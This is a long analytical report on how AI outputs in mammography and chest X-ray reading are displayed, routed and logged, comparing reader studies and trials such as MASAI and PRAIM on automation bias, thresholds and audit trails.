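Hall gives the sensitivity with three zones as 95% in the text but 93% in the summary, and 95% fits the reported negative predictive value of 94.6% better. At 95% sensitivity, five of every 100 cancers are missed, which implies about 88 correctly cleared healthy women. At 93%, the number would be about 123. The same calculation gives about 76 without AI and 66 with standard AI. Specificity did not differ significantly between the three conditions, so 88 is more plausible than 123. The calculation is approximate because the published percentages may be averages over several readers.

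These figures also imply that roughly half of the mammograms contained cancer, unless readers recalled most of the healthy women. In ordinary screening, readers without AI would already have a negative predictive value above 99%, so the large gain on this measure would almost disappear.

The gain in sensitivity is harder to dismiss, but it is surprisingly large. If readers' sensitivity is 22 percentage points higher than with standard AI and they clear as many healthy women, their AUC should normally be higher too, but it did not differ significantly. The study may have been too small to detect the change. Hall doesn't give the number of readers or mammograms, and Manisha Bahl, one of the researchers, said larger reader studies are needed.

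The three zones could reduce errors by withholding advice where it does harm, as mid-range probabilities did harm in the chest X-ray experiment. But they can protect readers only from errors that fall in the uncertain zone. HealthDay's *AI mammography interpretation model with uncertainty quantifications can reduce radiologist workload* gives some evidence that the AI is more error-prone there, as it had a lower AUC on the examinations it classed as uncertain. A cancer that the AI misses with high confidence would still end up in the rule-out zone, and labelling that result reliable could reassure readers even more than a missing outline does.

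Other experiments provide little evidence about which format is best. Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues showed pathologists a percentage and a "high" or "low" label together, so the effects of the two formats can't be separated. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, researchers gave 20 residents 15 synthetic written cases and varied whether the AI's estimate fitted the case, but not how the estimate was displayed.

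### Heatmaps and outlines beside the result

An explanation gives readers something to check. If a heatmap centres on a surgical clip, for example, they have reason to doubt the result. Pesapane warns that a heatmap shows which part of the image the AI relied on but not why that part mattered, and that it can make a wrong assessment more convincing. Two experiments seem to give conflicting results on which effect is stronger.

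Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues found in *Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation* (2026) that heatmaps roughly halved the rate at which radiologists followed wrong recommendations. The readings took place between March and June 2024. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes the method. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms three times, with at least a month between sessions. They worked first without AI, then with AI recommendations, and finally with recommendations and heatmaps. The researchers secretly moved 30% of the recommendations up or down by one BI-RADS-like category.

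Six readers each saw the 60 altered recommendations, giving 360 readings in each AI session. The recommendation appeared before the reader's own decision in half of these readings and after it in the other half.

| When the altered recommendation appeared | Recommendation only | With heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Before the reader's decision | 36.1% | 17.8% |
| After the reader's decision | 33.9% | 17.2% |

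*Share of altered cases in which the wrong recommendation misled the reader, from Pesapane and colleagues. Each percentage covers 180 readings.*

The two least experienced radiologists improved the most. When recommendations came first, they followed 41.7% of the altered ones without heatmaps and 20.0% with them. The overall benefit is smaller after adjusting for other factors. The adjusted odds ratio of 0.56 would reduce a rate of 36.1% to about 24%, not 17.8%.

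The other experiment took place in 2022. RSNA's *Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* (2024) describes how Drew Prinster, Amama Mahmood and colleagues gave eight chest X-rays to 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists. A sham AI gave a correct diagnosis for six X-rays and a wrong one for the other two. One group saw the diagnosis with a box around the relevant part of the image. The other saw it with a typical example of the same disease for comparison.

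| AI diagnosis | Physicians' accuracy with a box | Physicians' accuracy with an example image |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |

*Results from Prinster and colleagues.*

Boxes made physicians more accurate when the AI was right, probably because the boxes showed them where to look. For a rib fracture that many of them otherwise missed, accuracy was 64% with a box and 46% with an example image. Physicians also followed the AI's diagnosis more quickly when it came with a box, whether the diagnosis was right or wrong.

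When the AI was wrong, physicians were 2.5 points less accurate with boxes than with example images, but this difference could easily be due to chance (the rough 95% confidence interval runs from 11 points worse to 6 points better). Boxes therefore did not protect physicians from the AI's errors nearly as well as heatmaps seemed to protect the radiologists in Milan. Even if the loss is real, boxes would still improve average accuracy as long as the AI is right in more than a quarter of cases.

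#### Why the two experiments disagree

The order of the sessions could explain some of the improvement in Milan. All six radiologists saw the heatmaps in the last session, after reading the same mammograms twice. They may have remembered some cases, or noticed that the AI's category was sometimes slightly wrong. Either could have made them less likely to follow a wrong recommendation, even without a heatmap. Showing heatmaps to half of the readers in the second session and the other half in the third would have helped separate the effect of the heatmaps from the effect of session order.

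The way the researchers created the errors may matter even more. In the Milan study, they changed the AI's recommendation but kept the network's own heatmap, made with a method called Grad-CAM, so the heatmap probably still reflected the original result. If they raised a benign result to a more suspicious category, a heatmap with no convincing suspicious area could have revealed the change. A real error would often give no such clue, because the recommendation and the heatmap would both come from the same faulty analysis.

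In the chest X-ray experiment, radiologists drew the boxes and chose the example images for the sham AI's diagnoses, so even a wrong diagnosis came with an explanation that supported it. This resembles a real error in which the software mistakes a harmless shadow for disease and highlights the shadow. But human experts may draw more plausible boxes than software would.

The studies also made different comparisons. Pesapane and colleagues compared heatmaps with no explanation, while Prinster's team compared two kinds of explanation, boxes and example images. If the example images made physicians more careful, boxes could seem useless by comparison and still be better than no explanation. The errors also differed in size. A radiologist who is unsure between two neighbouring BI-RADS categories may need only a small hint to reject the wrong one, but a physician who has overlooked a fracture won't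 find it from a box around something else.

Heatmaps can also make readers distrust a correct diagnosis. In 2022, Rainey, Bond and colleagues showed 12 British radiographers X-rays of arms and shoulders, then the AI's heatmaps, and then its diagnoses (*Reporting radiographers' interaction with Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). For abnormal examinations, the radiographers disagreed with the heatmap 45.8% of the time but agreed with the diagnosis in 26 of 30 presentations. Their trust was more closely related to their agreement with the heatmap than to their agreement with the diagnosis. A poorly placed heatmap could therefore lead readers to disregard an AI tool that is usually right.

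#### What the displayed confidence did

Prinster's team also gave each AI diagnosis a confidence score between 65% and 94%. They found no clear effect of the score on how confident physicians were in their own diagnoses or how useful they found the AI. When the AI was correct, physicians who were not radiologists benefited more from boxes than from example images only if the AI's confidence was 80% or more, and radiologists only if it was below 80%.

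The non-radiologists may have found a box especially persuasive when it came with a high confidence score, and the radiologists may have been especially sceptical of an example image with a low score. But the experiment can't separate the effect of the score from that of the explanation's quality, because the researchers drew more precise boxes and chose more typical examples when the confidence was high.

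The scores were also random, so a diagnosis with 90% confidence was no more likely to be right than one with 70%. Physicians could not have become more accurate by following the scores. The experiment can show whether a score influences physicians, but not whether an informative score would help them catch errors.

### Showing the AI before or after the reader decides

People who are unsure often start from an initial estimate and adjust it until they are satisfied, which psychologists call anchoring and adjustment. Branch, Santana and Hegdé (2022), in *Biasing Influence of ‘Mental Shortcuts’ on Diagnostic Decision-Making*, studied this in mammography and found that radiologists can overlook breast cancer when earlier diagnostic information is available. Radiologists who see the AI's result first may start from it and adjust too little. If they read the image before seeing the AI's result,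 they start from their own answer, which should make it easier to resist wrong advice but also harder to accept good advice.

There is only weak evidence that radiologists are less likely to be misled by AI if they read the image before seeing its recommendation. In the Milan study, wrong recommendations misled radiologists in 36.1% of readings when shown before the radiologist's own read and 33.9% when shown after it. The difference could be due to chance, but the experiment was too small to rule out a benefit of about 12 percentage points. With heatmaps, the two rates were almost identical.

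The two rates also measure slightly different things. When the recommendation came second, the researchers counted only readings in which a correct answer was abandoned, but divided by all 180 readings. If readers were initially right in 86% of these, their accuracy without AI on the unaltered cases, they gave up about 39% of their correct answers. When the recommendation came first, the rate may include mistakes readers would have made anyway. Reading the images before seeing the AI's recommendation could therefore offer even less protection than the percentages suggest.

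Looking at the image first also does not reliably prevent errors. In Prinster's experiment, physicians had to open each X-ray before the AI's diagnosis appeared, but they did not have to record their own diagnosis first. When the AI was wrong, they reached the correct diagnosis only about a quarter of the time. Some of them would probably have been wrong without AI too, but the experiment had no group without AI for comparison.

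Rainey and colleagues also showed radiographers the images before any AI output, but only two of the 12 said they would change their minds in response to both the heatmap and the diagnosis. The radiographers mostly agreed with the AI's diagnoses, so they had few reasons to change. They might also act differently at work from how they said they would. The study used the radiographers' own consensus as the reference standard, so it can't show whether changing their minds more often would have made them more accurate.

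Recording an answer before seeing the AI's result also takes time. Five seconds would add 15% to 20% to the median reading times in the Nottingham mammography experiment. Thinking about the AI's result afterwards can take longer. Physicians in the 2022 chest X-ray experiment spent an average of 19 to 24 seconds on it after looking at the image. Hospitals could save some of this time by showing the AI's result only when it differs from the reader's answer.

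Pesapane says reading the images before opening the AI's output is the easiest way to guard against anchoring on its answer, but his own experiment gives little evidence that this works. A stronger reason to read first is that a record of the initial read shows when the AI changed the reader's mind.

### Choosing how many regions to mark

The threshold at which the AI is most accurate on its own may not be the best one for a reader using the AI. Taib and colleagues recommend setting the threshold with missed cancers in mind, but a simple calculation shows the downside of doing so.

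In the earlier example, the software marks 90% of women with cancer and 20% of healthy women. If a lower threshold raised these figures to 95% and 40%, then among 1,000 women of whom 6 have cancer, the number of unmarked cancers would fall from 0.6 to 0.3, but the number of healthy women marked would rise from about 199 to 398. The software would therefore mark more than 600 additional healthy women for each additional cancer it marked.

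The lower threshold also changes how readers should interpret the display. The likelihood ratio of a mark falls from 4.5 to about 2.4, so readers should take each mark less seriously. The likelihood ratio of a missing mark falls from 1/8 to 1/12, which makes it even more reassuring. Readers who don't adjust would recall too many healthy women, but adjusting would give them even more reason to dismiss the few cancers that remain unmarked.

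Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how well readers reject false marks and how long that takes them. The Nottingham experiment used a single threshold, so it doesn't show how the same readers would respond to a different one.

### Teaching readers about the AI's errors

Training could help readers recognise when a tool tends to fail. For example, readers who know that Transpara gives more false alarms in women with previous breast surgery can take an "elevated" result less seriously in those women. This is better than general suspicion because they still trust the tool's other results.

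A basic introduction to the AI is probably not enough to reduce errors. Agarwal and colleagues gave their radiologists one, but the AI still did not make them more accurate on average. The radiologists tended to count evidence twice when both they and the AI had used it, so they might have needed practice with such cases. The study had no untrained group, so the introduction may have helped, but not enough for the AI to improve their average accuracy.

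*The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, a pilot study in mammography, used videos to influence radiologists' attitudes instead. Three groups each watched a video about the strengths of medical AI, its limitations or both, and a control group watched none. General messages like these may change how much radiologists trust an AI tool, but they don't help radiologists tell which of its results are wrong.

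Radiologists can't easily learn what the AI misses from their own screening work, because its misses are so rare. A radiologist who reads 5,000 mammograms a year sees about 30 women with cancer, if 6 in 1,000 have it. If the AI misses a tenth of these cancers, the radiologist encounters three misses a year and may not find out about them until long afterwards. A hospital could collect such cases from all its radiologists and use them for teaching. AuntMinnieEurope reports a similar proposal for lessons based on disagreements between radiologists and AI. The proposal is plausible but largely untested. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* notes that breast imaging still has limited direct evidence on several of the biases such training would address.

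### Asking readers to judge the AI

A simpler idea is to ask readers, case by case, whether they think the AI is right, which might interrupt the habit of accepting its answer. Sakamoto, Harada and Shimizu (2024), in *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, tested this in 2023 with 20 Japanese physicians and found no benefit. The physicians read 20 medical histories rather than images, each with an AI system's list of ten possible diagnoses, and had three minutes per case to suggest up to three diagnoses of their own. Half of the lists included the correct diagnosis.

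The researchers randomly assigned ten of the physicians to also answer, for each case, whether the correct diagnosis was on the AI's list. These physicians made the correct diagnosis in 41.5% of cases, compared with 46% for the others. The difference could be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval runs from about 13 percentage points worse with the question to 4 points better, but a large benefit from this version of the question is unlikely.

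The answers suggest that the question failed because physicians often could not tell when the correct diagnosis was missing from the list. They noticed its absence only 36% of the time, but when it was on the list, they said so 87% of the time. They had little to go on except the medical history they had already read, and the question gave them no new information about the AI's reliability.

Physicians who judged the list correctly were also more likely to make the right diagnosis, at 54.5% compared with 20.8% for those who misjudged it. This difference does not show that judging the AI better led to better diagnoses, because a physician who already knows the diagnosis can check whether it is on the list.

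Sakamoto and colleagues contrast their prompt with warnings that improved performance in an earlier drone simulation. The system gave these warnings to people who were too confident in the AI as its accuracy fell. The uncertain zone in the mammography display is more like these warnings than a general question, because it appears only for cases where the AI is less reliable. Such prompts may be more promising, provided that the software can identify those cases at the hospital using it.

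### The evidence compared

| Design choice | Main evidence | Effect | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three reliability zones instead of standard AI output | Conference study reported by Hall | Sensitivity of 95% instead of 73.3%, with no significant change in specificity or AUC | Weak: one preliminary study with far more cancers than in screening |
| Confidence percentage | Prinster and colleagues, 220 physicians | No clear effect on physicians' own confidence; mixed effects on accuracy | Weak: random scores, and better explanations beside high ones |
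| Heatmap instead of no explanation | Pesapane and colleagues, 6 radiologists | Followed 17.8% of wrong recommendations instead of 36.1% | Weak: heatmaps always came last, and the errors were artificial |
| Box instead of an example image | Prinster and colleagues, 220 physicians | Accuracy of 92.8% instead of 85.3% when the AI was right; no clear difference when it was wrong | Moderate when the AI was right, weak when it was wrong |
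| AI result after a pre-AI read | Pesapane and colleagues, 6 radiologists | Wrong recommendations misled readers in 33.9% of readings instead of 36.1% | Weak: few readers, and the two rates are not fully comparable |
| Lower threshold for marks | Taib and colleagues, 10 readers | Unknown; would expose some missed cancers but add false marks | Very weak: the experiment used one threshold |
| Training on the AI | Agarwal and colleagues, 227 radiologists | No average gain from AI after basic training | Very weak: no untrained group for comparison |
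| Asking whether the AI is right | Sakamoto and colleagues, 20 physicians | Accuracy of 41.5% instead of 46%, possibly due to chance | Weak for imaging: a small study of written cases |

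## Should the score be shown to the reader or used to decide who reads the case?

All the displays compared so far show the reader the AI's result. A hospital can instead use the score in the background to decide how many people read a scan, in what order they read it, or whether they see the AI's output at all. Readers then have fewer probabilities to combine with their own judgement, a task that the radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment by Agarwal and colleagues did badly.

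Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider ‘division of labor’* describes a commentary in which Pranav Rajpurkar, who co-founded a radiology AI company, and the cardiologist Eric Topol support this approach. They argue that giving AI and radiologists separate tasks avoids both automation bias and automation neglect. In one of their models, the AI handles some cases, radiologists handle others, and the two share the rest. Based on their calculation, Agarwal and colleagues also favoured dividing up the cases, but nobody had worked under the arrangement they recommended.

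### A rule with two thresholds

Suppose a breast screening programme normally has two radiologists read every mammogram. It screens 10,000 women, 60 of whom have cancer, and an AI tool scores each mammogram from 0 to 100. The programme chooses thresholds of 30 and 95 and applies this rule:

1. If the score is below 30, one radiologist reads the mammogram.
2. If the score is from 30 to 94, two radiologists read it and see nothing from the AI.
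3. If the score is 95 or more, two radiologists read it, and an alert appears if both of them clear it.

| Score | Women | Women with cancer | Readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 30 | 6,000 | 2 | 6,000 |
| 30–94 | 3,800 | 18 | 7,600 |
| 95 or more | 200 | 40 | 400 |

*Invented figures for a programme of 10,000 women.*

Removing the second reader from the lowest group cuts the radiologists' readings by 30%, from 20,000 to 14,000. Suppose one radiologist finds 75% of cancers and two together find 85%. The programme then misses 0.2 more cancers in the lowest group, on average. In the highest group, two readers would miss six of the 40 cancers, but if the alert makes them recall half of those women, the programme finds three more.

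The lower threshold depends on what a second reading is worth. If *r* is the cancer rate in a group and *g* is the second reader's gain in sensitivity, a second reading finds *r* × *g* extra cancers on average. Leaving false alarms aside, it is worthwhile when

*r* × *g* × *c*(FN) > cost of a reading,

where *c*(FN) is again the cost of a missed disease. With *g* at 10 percentage points, the second reader would find one extra cancer per 30,000 readings in the lowest group and one per 2,100 or so in the middle group. A programme that would accept 10,000 readings for one more cancer should drop the second reader only in the lowest group.

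### The MASAI trial

The Swedish randomised trial MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested a rule of this kind. It assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to standard double reading without AI between April 2021 and December 2022. In the AI group, the AI system Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, which determined the number of readers (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected*).

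| Risk score | Readers | AI output they could see | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | One | Risk score | 6 in 30,464 examinations |
| 8–9 | One | Risk score; marks on the image after a first look | 30 in 6,351 |
| 10 | Two | Risk score; marks on the image after a first look | 208 in 2,875 |

The cancer counts come from *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023), which analysed the first 80,000 women. Radiologists saw the risk score in the worklist before they opened the image. The marks, each with its own score from 1 to 98, stayed hidden until the radiologist turned them on at the end of the reading. The software also flagged the roughly 1% of examinations with the highest scores, and radiologists were instructed to recall these women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

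Lång and colleagues wanted the score to influence the radiologists. They expected radiologists to raise fewer false alarms when they knew an examination was low-risk, and to miss fewer cancers when they knew it was high-risk. The score would also influence an ideal radiologist in this way, since cancer was several hundred times as common at a score of 10 as at scores of 1 to 7.

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported follow-up results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*. They counted interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not find and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one.

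| | AI-supported screening | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Screen readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

*Results from Hernström and colleagues and Gommers and colleagues.*

AI-supported screening needed 44% fewer readings and did not raise the rate of interval cancers by more than 20%, the researchers' limit. The ratio of the rate with AI support to the rate without it was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), so the trial did not show that AI support made interval cancers rarer.

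The gain in sensitivity is hard to interpret. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group than in the other group, but the interval cancer rates correspond to only about 11 fewer women with cancers found afterwards (about 82 compared with 93). Sensitivity here is the share of all these cancers that screening found, so it rises with every extra cancer found, including one that would not have caused symptoms for many years. Some of the extra cancers may be harmless ones that women are better off not knowing about. However, Hernström and colleagues report that 53 of the 76 were invasive, and that the AI group had no more of the lowest-grade non-invasive cancers of the milk ducts than the other group.

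#### Routing and display together

MASAI cannot isolate the effect of displaying a score, because readers in the AI group also saw the AI's marks and had special instructions for the highest scores, and most examinations had one reader instead of two. Removing a reader would normally reduce the number of cancers found, so the increase probably came from the information on the screen or the instructions. Separating their effects would take a third group with the same number of readers for each score but no AI output on display.

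Another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, came closer to testing routing alone. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, radiologists in the study read without seeing the AI's results, and examinations above a set score went to a consensus meeting even if the radiologists had cleared them. Hernström and colleagues put the increase in cancers found in that study and a Hungarian one at 4% to 5%, compared with 29% in MASAI. They suggest that giving radiologists the AI's information while they read may explain part of the difference. The studies also used different software, which may also contribute, and the 29% figure is uncertain, with a confidence interval from 9% to 51%.

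Radiologists in MASAI recalled only 39% of the women with the highest 1% of scores, despite the instructions, so they were not simply following the AI. Among the first 80,000 women, 136 of the 189 they recalled from this group had cancer. Lång and colleagues conclude that the AI did not seem to cause harmful automation bias, because the rate of false alarms stayed the same. But false alarms can reveal only errors of commission. If a radiologist read less carefully after seeing a low score and missed a cancer, it would appear among the interval cancers. In earlier studies of the same version of the AI, 45% of interval cancers had a score of 10, so under the MASAI rule more than half would have gone to a single reader who could see a lower score. The overall interval cancer rate did not rise, which limits how much harm showing low scores can have done, but better detection at high scores could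 have hidden some of that harm.

The effect of the score may also change as readers get used to it. Radiologists found 20% more cancers in the AI group among the first 80,000 women and 29% more over the whole trial. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists learned to use the tool and came to trust it more, though chance could also explain the change. Lång and colleagues warn that growing trust could eventually lead to over-reliance.

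### Showing the result only when the AI is confident

In the German study PRAIM, two radiologists read every mammogram, and the score controlled only what appeared on the screen. The study, reported in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025), followed 461,818 women screened at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Some radiologists used a viewer with an AI system made by Vara, a company that employed some of the researchers.

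The system had two thresholds. It tagged the least suspicious examinations, nearly 60% of the total, as "normal" in the worklist. For the most suspicious 1.5%, it raised an alert and outlined the region, but only after a radiologist had judged the examination unsuspicious. It showed nothing for the rest. The radiologist therefore never saw an uncertain result, the kind that did harm in the chest X-ray experiment.

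At least one radiologist used the AI viewer for 260,739 women. The alerts among them led to the following:

| Step | Examinations |
|---|---|
| The score passed the alert threshold | 3,959 |
| A radiologist cleared the examination and saw the alert | 2,233 |
| The radiologist accepted the alert | 1,077 |
| The woman came back for more tests | 541 |
| The tests found cancer | 204 |

*Alerts in the AI group, from Eisemann and colleagues.*

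Radiologists accepted about half of the alerts they saw, and roughly one in 11 of all the alerts seen led to a cancer diagnosis. These 204 cancers were 12% of all those found in the AI group. Eisemann and colleagues write that the radiologists would otherwise have missed them, but each mammogram had a second reader who might have found some of them anyway, so 204 is best taken as an upper limit on the extra cancers found through the alerts. The 1,156 rejected alerts might include further cancers, which only a longer follow-up could reveal.

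The researchers estimate that screening found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, while recalls were slightly lower with AI, at 37.4 per 1,000 compared with 38.3. These comparisons are weaker than those in MASAI because the radiologists chose whether to use the AI viewer for each examination. Some used the viewer to read examinations tagged "normal" and then switched to their usual software for the others, partly because it had better tools for examining suspicious areas. The group without AI therefore included a disproportionate number of suspicious mammograms.

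The researchers learned of this habit while still collecting data, and changed their analysis to adjust for which radiologists read the examination and whether the AI had tagged it. The adjustment makes a large difference. Without it, the AI group had more recalls than the other group (44.5 per 1,000 against 38.4), and the cancer detection rates were closer together (6.4 and 6.0). Several checks supported the adjusted results, including one that looked for an effect where there should be none, but no adjustment can fully replace random assignment. The counts of alerts and the cancers that followed do not depend on the adjustment.

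### Learning when to defer

In the two Swedish and German programmes, people chose the thresholds. CoDoC (Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow), an early method from Google researchers, instead learns from past cases which scores should send a case to a clinician. It can be added to an existing AI product without changing the product. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral to clinicians* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) first described the method as a preprint, and the journal version followed in 2023.

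CoDoC needs three facts about each past case: the AI's score, the clinician's opinion, and the true diagnosis. From these it estimates how often the clinician is right at each score, for diseased and healthy people separately. Suppose the AI would call a case with score *z* positive. Handing the case to a clinician is then better if

(1 − λ) × (share of healthy people who score *z* and whom the clinician clears) > λ × (share of diseased people who score *z* and whom the clinician misses).

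The number λ, between 0 and 1, is the weight the hospital gives to sensitivity. A similar rule covers cases the AI would call negative.

For example, a range of scores might contain 2% of healthy women and 10% of women with cancer. If clinicians would clear three-quarters of the healthy women in that range and miss a fifth of the cancers, they would clear 1.5% of all healthy women and miss 2% of all cancers. With λ at 0.5, the left side is 0.75% and the right side is 1%, so the AI's positive result should stand. With λ at 0.4, the left side is 0.9% and the right side is 0.8%, so a clinician should decide.

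Past cases include few cancers, so a simple search for the best thresholds can find many that perform equally well on those cases but differently on new ones. Dvijotham and colleagues had only 243 cancers for fitting the rule in their British mammography data, so they smoothed the estimates by also using cases with similar scores to calculate the estimate for each score.

They then tested CoDoC on mammograms from 25,856 British women screened between 2012 and 2015. When it passed only some cases to standard double reading, specificity was 96.9%, compared with 96.1% for double reading of every case, and sensitivity was about the same. The researchers report 25% fewer false positives, although these specificities imply a reduction of about 20%. Clinicians' workload would have fallen by 66%.

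For tuberculosis on chest X-rays, CoDoC reduced false positives by 5% to 15% with three of five commercial AI products. With the other two, the researchers showed that no rule based on the score could have significantly improved the results. A score can rank patients well and still contain little information about when a clinician would do better than the AI.

All of these tests used clinicians' past opinions. Google DeepMind (2023) itself calls the medical settings hypothetical. Clinicians who received only the cases that CoDoC passed to them would know that the AI could not settle those cases, so they might read them differently.

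*CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* later extended the idea to scarring of the liver. Radiologists were better at diagnosing cirrhosis, the most advanced stage, and the model was better at early scarring. Dividing the cases between them reduced the number that radiologists had to assess by 74% to 92%. *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes another such system, in which a language model passes uncertain cases to a clinician with a written guide to the reasons for and against a diagnosis. The guide may save the clinician time, but it carries the same risk as other persuasive explanations, which made readers more likely to accept wrong answers in the experiment by Song's team.

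### Thresholds need local data too

Using the score to decide who reads a case still requires calibration, but the requirement is easier to meet. A displayed probability has to match the actual cancer rate at every value, while a routing rule only needs the right cancer rate on each side of its thresholds. A hospital can choose thresholds that achieve this even if the scores are not probabilities.

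Thresholds copied from another hospital may not work as intended. Transpara's settings should have given about a tenth of the examinations in MASAI a score of 10, but only 7.2% received it. If a full tenth had, the extra second readings would have reduced the workload saving from 44% to about 43%. The difference could be larger elsewhere. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a meta-analysis, reports an average AUC of 0.89 for these tools but estimates that the AUC in a new programme could be anywhere from 0.73 to 0.96, and therefore recommends local validation.

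A software update can also move patients across a threshold. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms* compared two versions of a tool on the same kind of 10-point scale. The newer version gave a score of 10 to 93.5% of screen-detected cancers, and the older one to 87.1%. Under the MASAI rule, the update would halve the share of these cancers that go to a single reader, from 12.9% to 6.5%. It would not help with interval cancers, about 45% of which scored 10 with either version.

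Scores that are too high are easier to notice than scores that are too low. If a new scanner makes all the scores too high, more examinations go to two readers, and the department will soon notice the extra work. If it makes them too low, the workload falls, and some women with cancer have their examinations read by one reader instead of two. The hospital may not discover this until the women develop symptoms.

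### What a "normal" tag does to the reader

A tag that marks an examination as normal could make radiologists look less carefully, which is the omission error from the aviation experiments. In PRAIM, the median reading time was 16 seconds for tagged examinations and 30 seconds for those without a tag or an alert. The tag may have caused some of that difference, but normal mammograms are also easier to read, and the researchers could not measure how long radiologists took without AI.

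The group without AI offers a rough comparison, because the system also classified those mammograms.

| Examinations that the AI classed as normal | AI group | Group without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 154,891 | 107,164 |
| Recalls per 1,000 | 12.3 | 10.8 |
| Cancers found per 100,000 | 13 | 23 |

*Calculated from the counts that Eisemann and colleagues report.*

Radiologists in the AI group found cancer in these women just over half as often, which could be expected if the tag made them less careful. But they also recalled slightly more of the women, which suggests the opposite. The cancer rates are based on only 20 and 25 cases, so the difference could be due to chance. The two groups also had different mixes of radiologists, and some radiologists in the group without AI had seen the tag in the worklist before they switched viewers. These figures are too weak to show that the tag does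 harm, but they are a reason to test it in a randomised trial.

If radiologists do give tagged examinations less attention, a programme might ask whether anyone should read them. The 20 cancers in the AI group took about 310,000 readings to find, or roughly 170 hours of reading per cancer at the average speed, and another 1,885 women were recalled but no cancer was found. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read the tagged examinations, the AI group would have had 16.7% more cancers found than the other group, instead of 17.6%, and 15% fewer recalls. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) describes a similar estimate from Norway, where AI triage could have cut reading by about 70% and missed 2.7% of the cancers found at screening. Both estimates are based on past examinations. A programme that stopped reading tagged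 examinations would also lose a way to detect when the AI had begun to miss more cancers.

### Silence is informative

The absence of an AI tag can also inform the reader. In PRAIM, 1,659 of the 1,679 cancers in the AI group were in the 105,848 examinations without a "normal" tag, a rate of about 16 per 1,000, compared with 6.4 per 1,000 for the whole group. A radiologist who opened an untagged mammogram could therefore know, before looking at it, that cancer was more than twice as likely as the group average.

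Radiologists may also search less carefully if they expect the software to alert them after a miss. If so, radiologists could have found some of the 204 cancers detected after an alert without the system. PRAIM did not measure how carefully radiologists searched, so the size of this effect is unknown.

Routing examinations by score can also reveal roughly what the score was. MASAI had separate worklists for single and double reading, so radiologists would have known an examination's risk group even if the hospital had hidden the numbers. A hospital that wants the first reader to judge the image without this information could put all examinations in one list and use the score only afterwards, to decide whether a second person reads the mammogram. But the first reader would then not know how common cancer is in the examination's risk group, and the MASAI researchers displayed the score to provide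 that information.

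## What does an audit trail record, and what does the law require?

Anyone investigating a missed cancer will want to know the AI's score and whether the reader saw it, even if the hospital only uses scores to route cases. The signed report often contains neither. An audit trail can supply both if the hospital and the software's maker set it up to record them. EU and US law leave much of that choice to the hospital and the maker.

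### The fields of a useful record

The table shows how an entry for one chest X-ray might look. The patient, the product and the reader, R17, are all invented.

| Field | Invented entry | Reason to record it |
|---|---|---|
| Image identifier | Examination CX-20418, taken 3 March 2026, 09:41 | Links the entry to the exact image |
| Model and version | ExampleCXR 3.2.1 | An update can change the scores |
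| Raw output | Nodule, right upper lung: 0.62 | Allows the hospital to check calibration |
| Threshold | 0.50 | Explains why the software marked the region |
| Display | Outline and "62%", shown to R17 at 10:14:32 | Establishes what the reader could have seen |
| Pre-AI read | "No nodule", 10:14:05 | Reveals whether the reader's answer changed |
| Final report | "No nodule", signed 10:17:48 | Gives the decision that reached the patient's doctor |
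| Override and reason | Yes: "Marked area is the end of the first rib, unchanged since 2023" | Helps others to learn from the disagreement |

An audit trail needs separate fields for the raw output and the display because a tool may hide part of what it calculates. The software in the Nottingham mammography experiment, for example, hid scores below 10. A log of the display alone would be blank whether a missed cancer scored 9 or 0, and a hospital considering lowering the threshold to 5 needs to distinguish between these cases.

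The version number matters because manufacturers can update a product while hospitals are using it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve a manufacturer's plan for future changes. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, explain that the manufacturer can then make those changes without a new marketing application for each one. Two patients X-rayed a month apart may therefore get results from different versions, and the same score may not mean the same thing for both.

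The time at which the AI's result was displayed shows whether a radiologist's "pre-AI" read came before it. In the MASAI trial, for example, the risk score in the worklist could have influenced any opinion that radiologists recorded before turning on the AI's marks. A log therefore has to cover worklist flags and "normal" tags as well as outlines on the image. Even then, it can show only what was on the screen, not whether the radiologist looked at it.

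The reason for an override is probably the hardest field to fill in well. A menu is quicker than free text but may omit the true reason. In the mammography study by Cîrlig and colleagues, for example, residents could not select that they had noticed something without the AI's help. Either kind of entry is more trustworthy if the system timestamps it and prevents later edits, because someone who writes down a reason after a cancer is found may be defending the decision.

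Hospitals could also ask readers for a reason when they change their own answer to match the AI's. Such a change is not an override, so a log that records reasons only for overrides would omit them in the cases where automation bias is most likely.

### Three records of the same result

Information about an AI result can end up in three places, and different people can read each of them.

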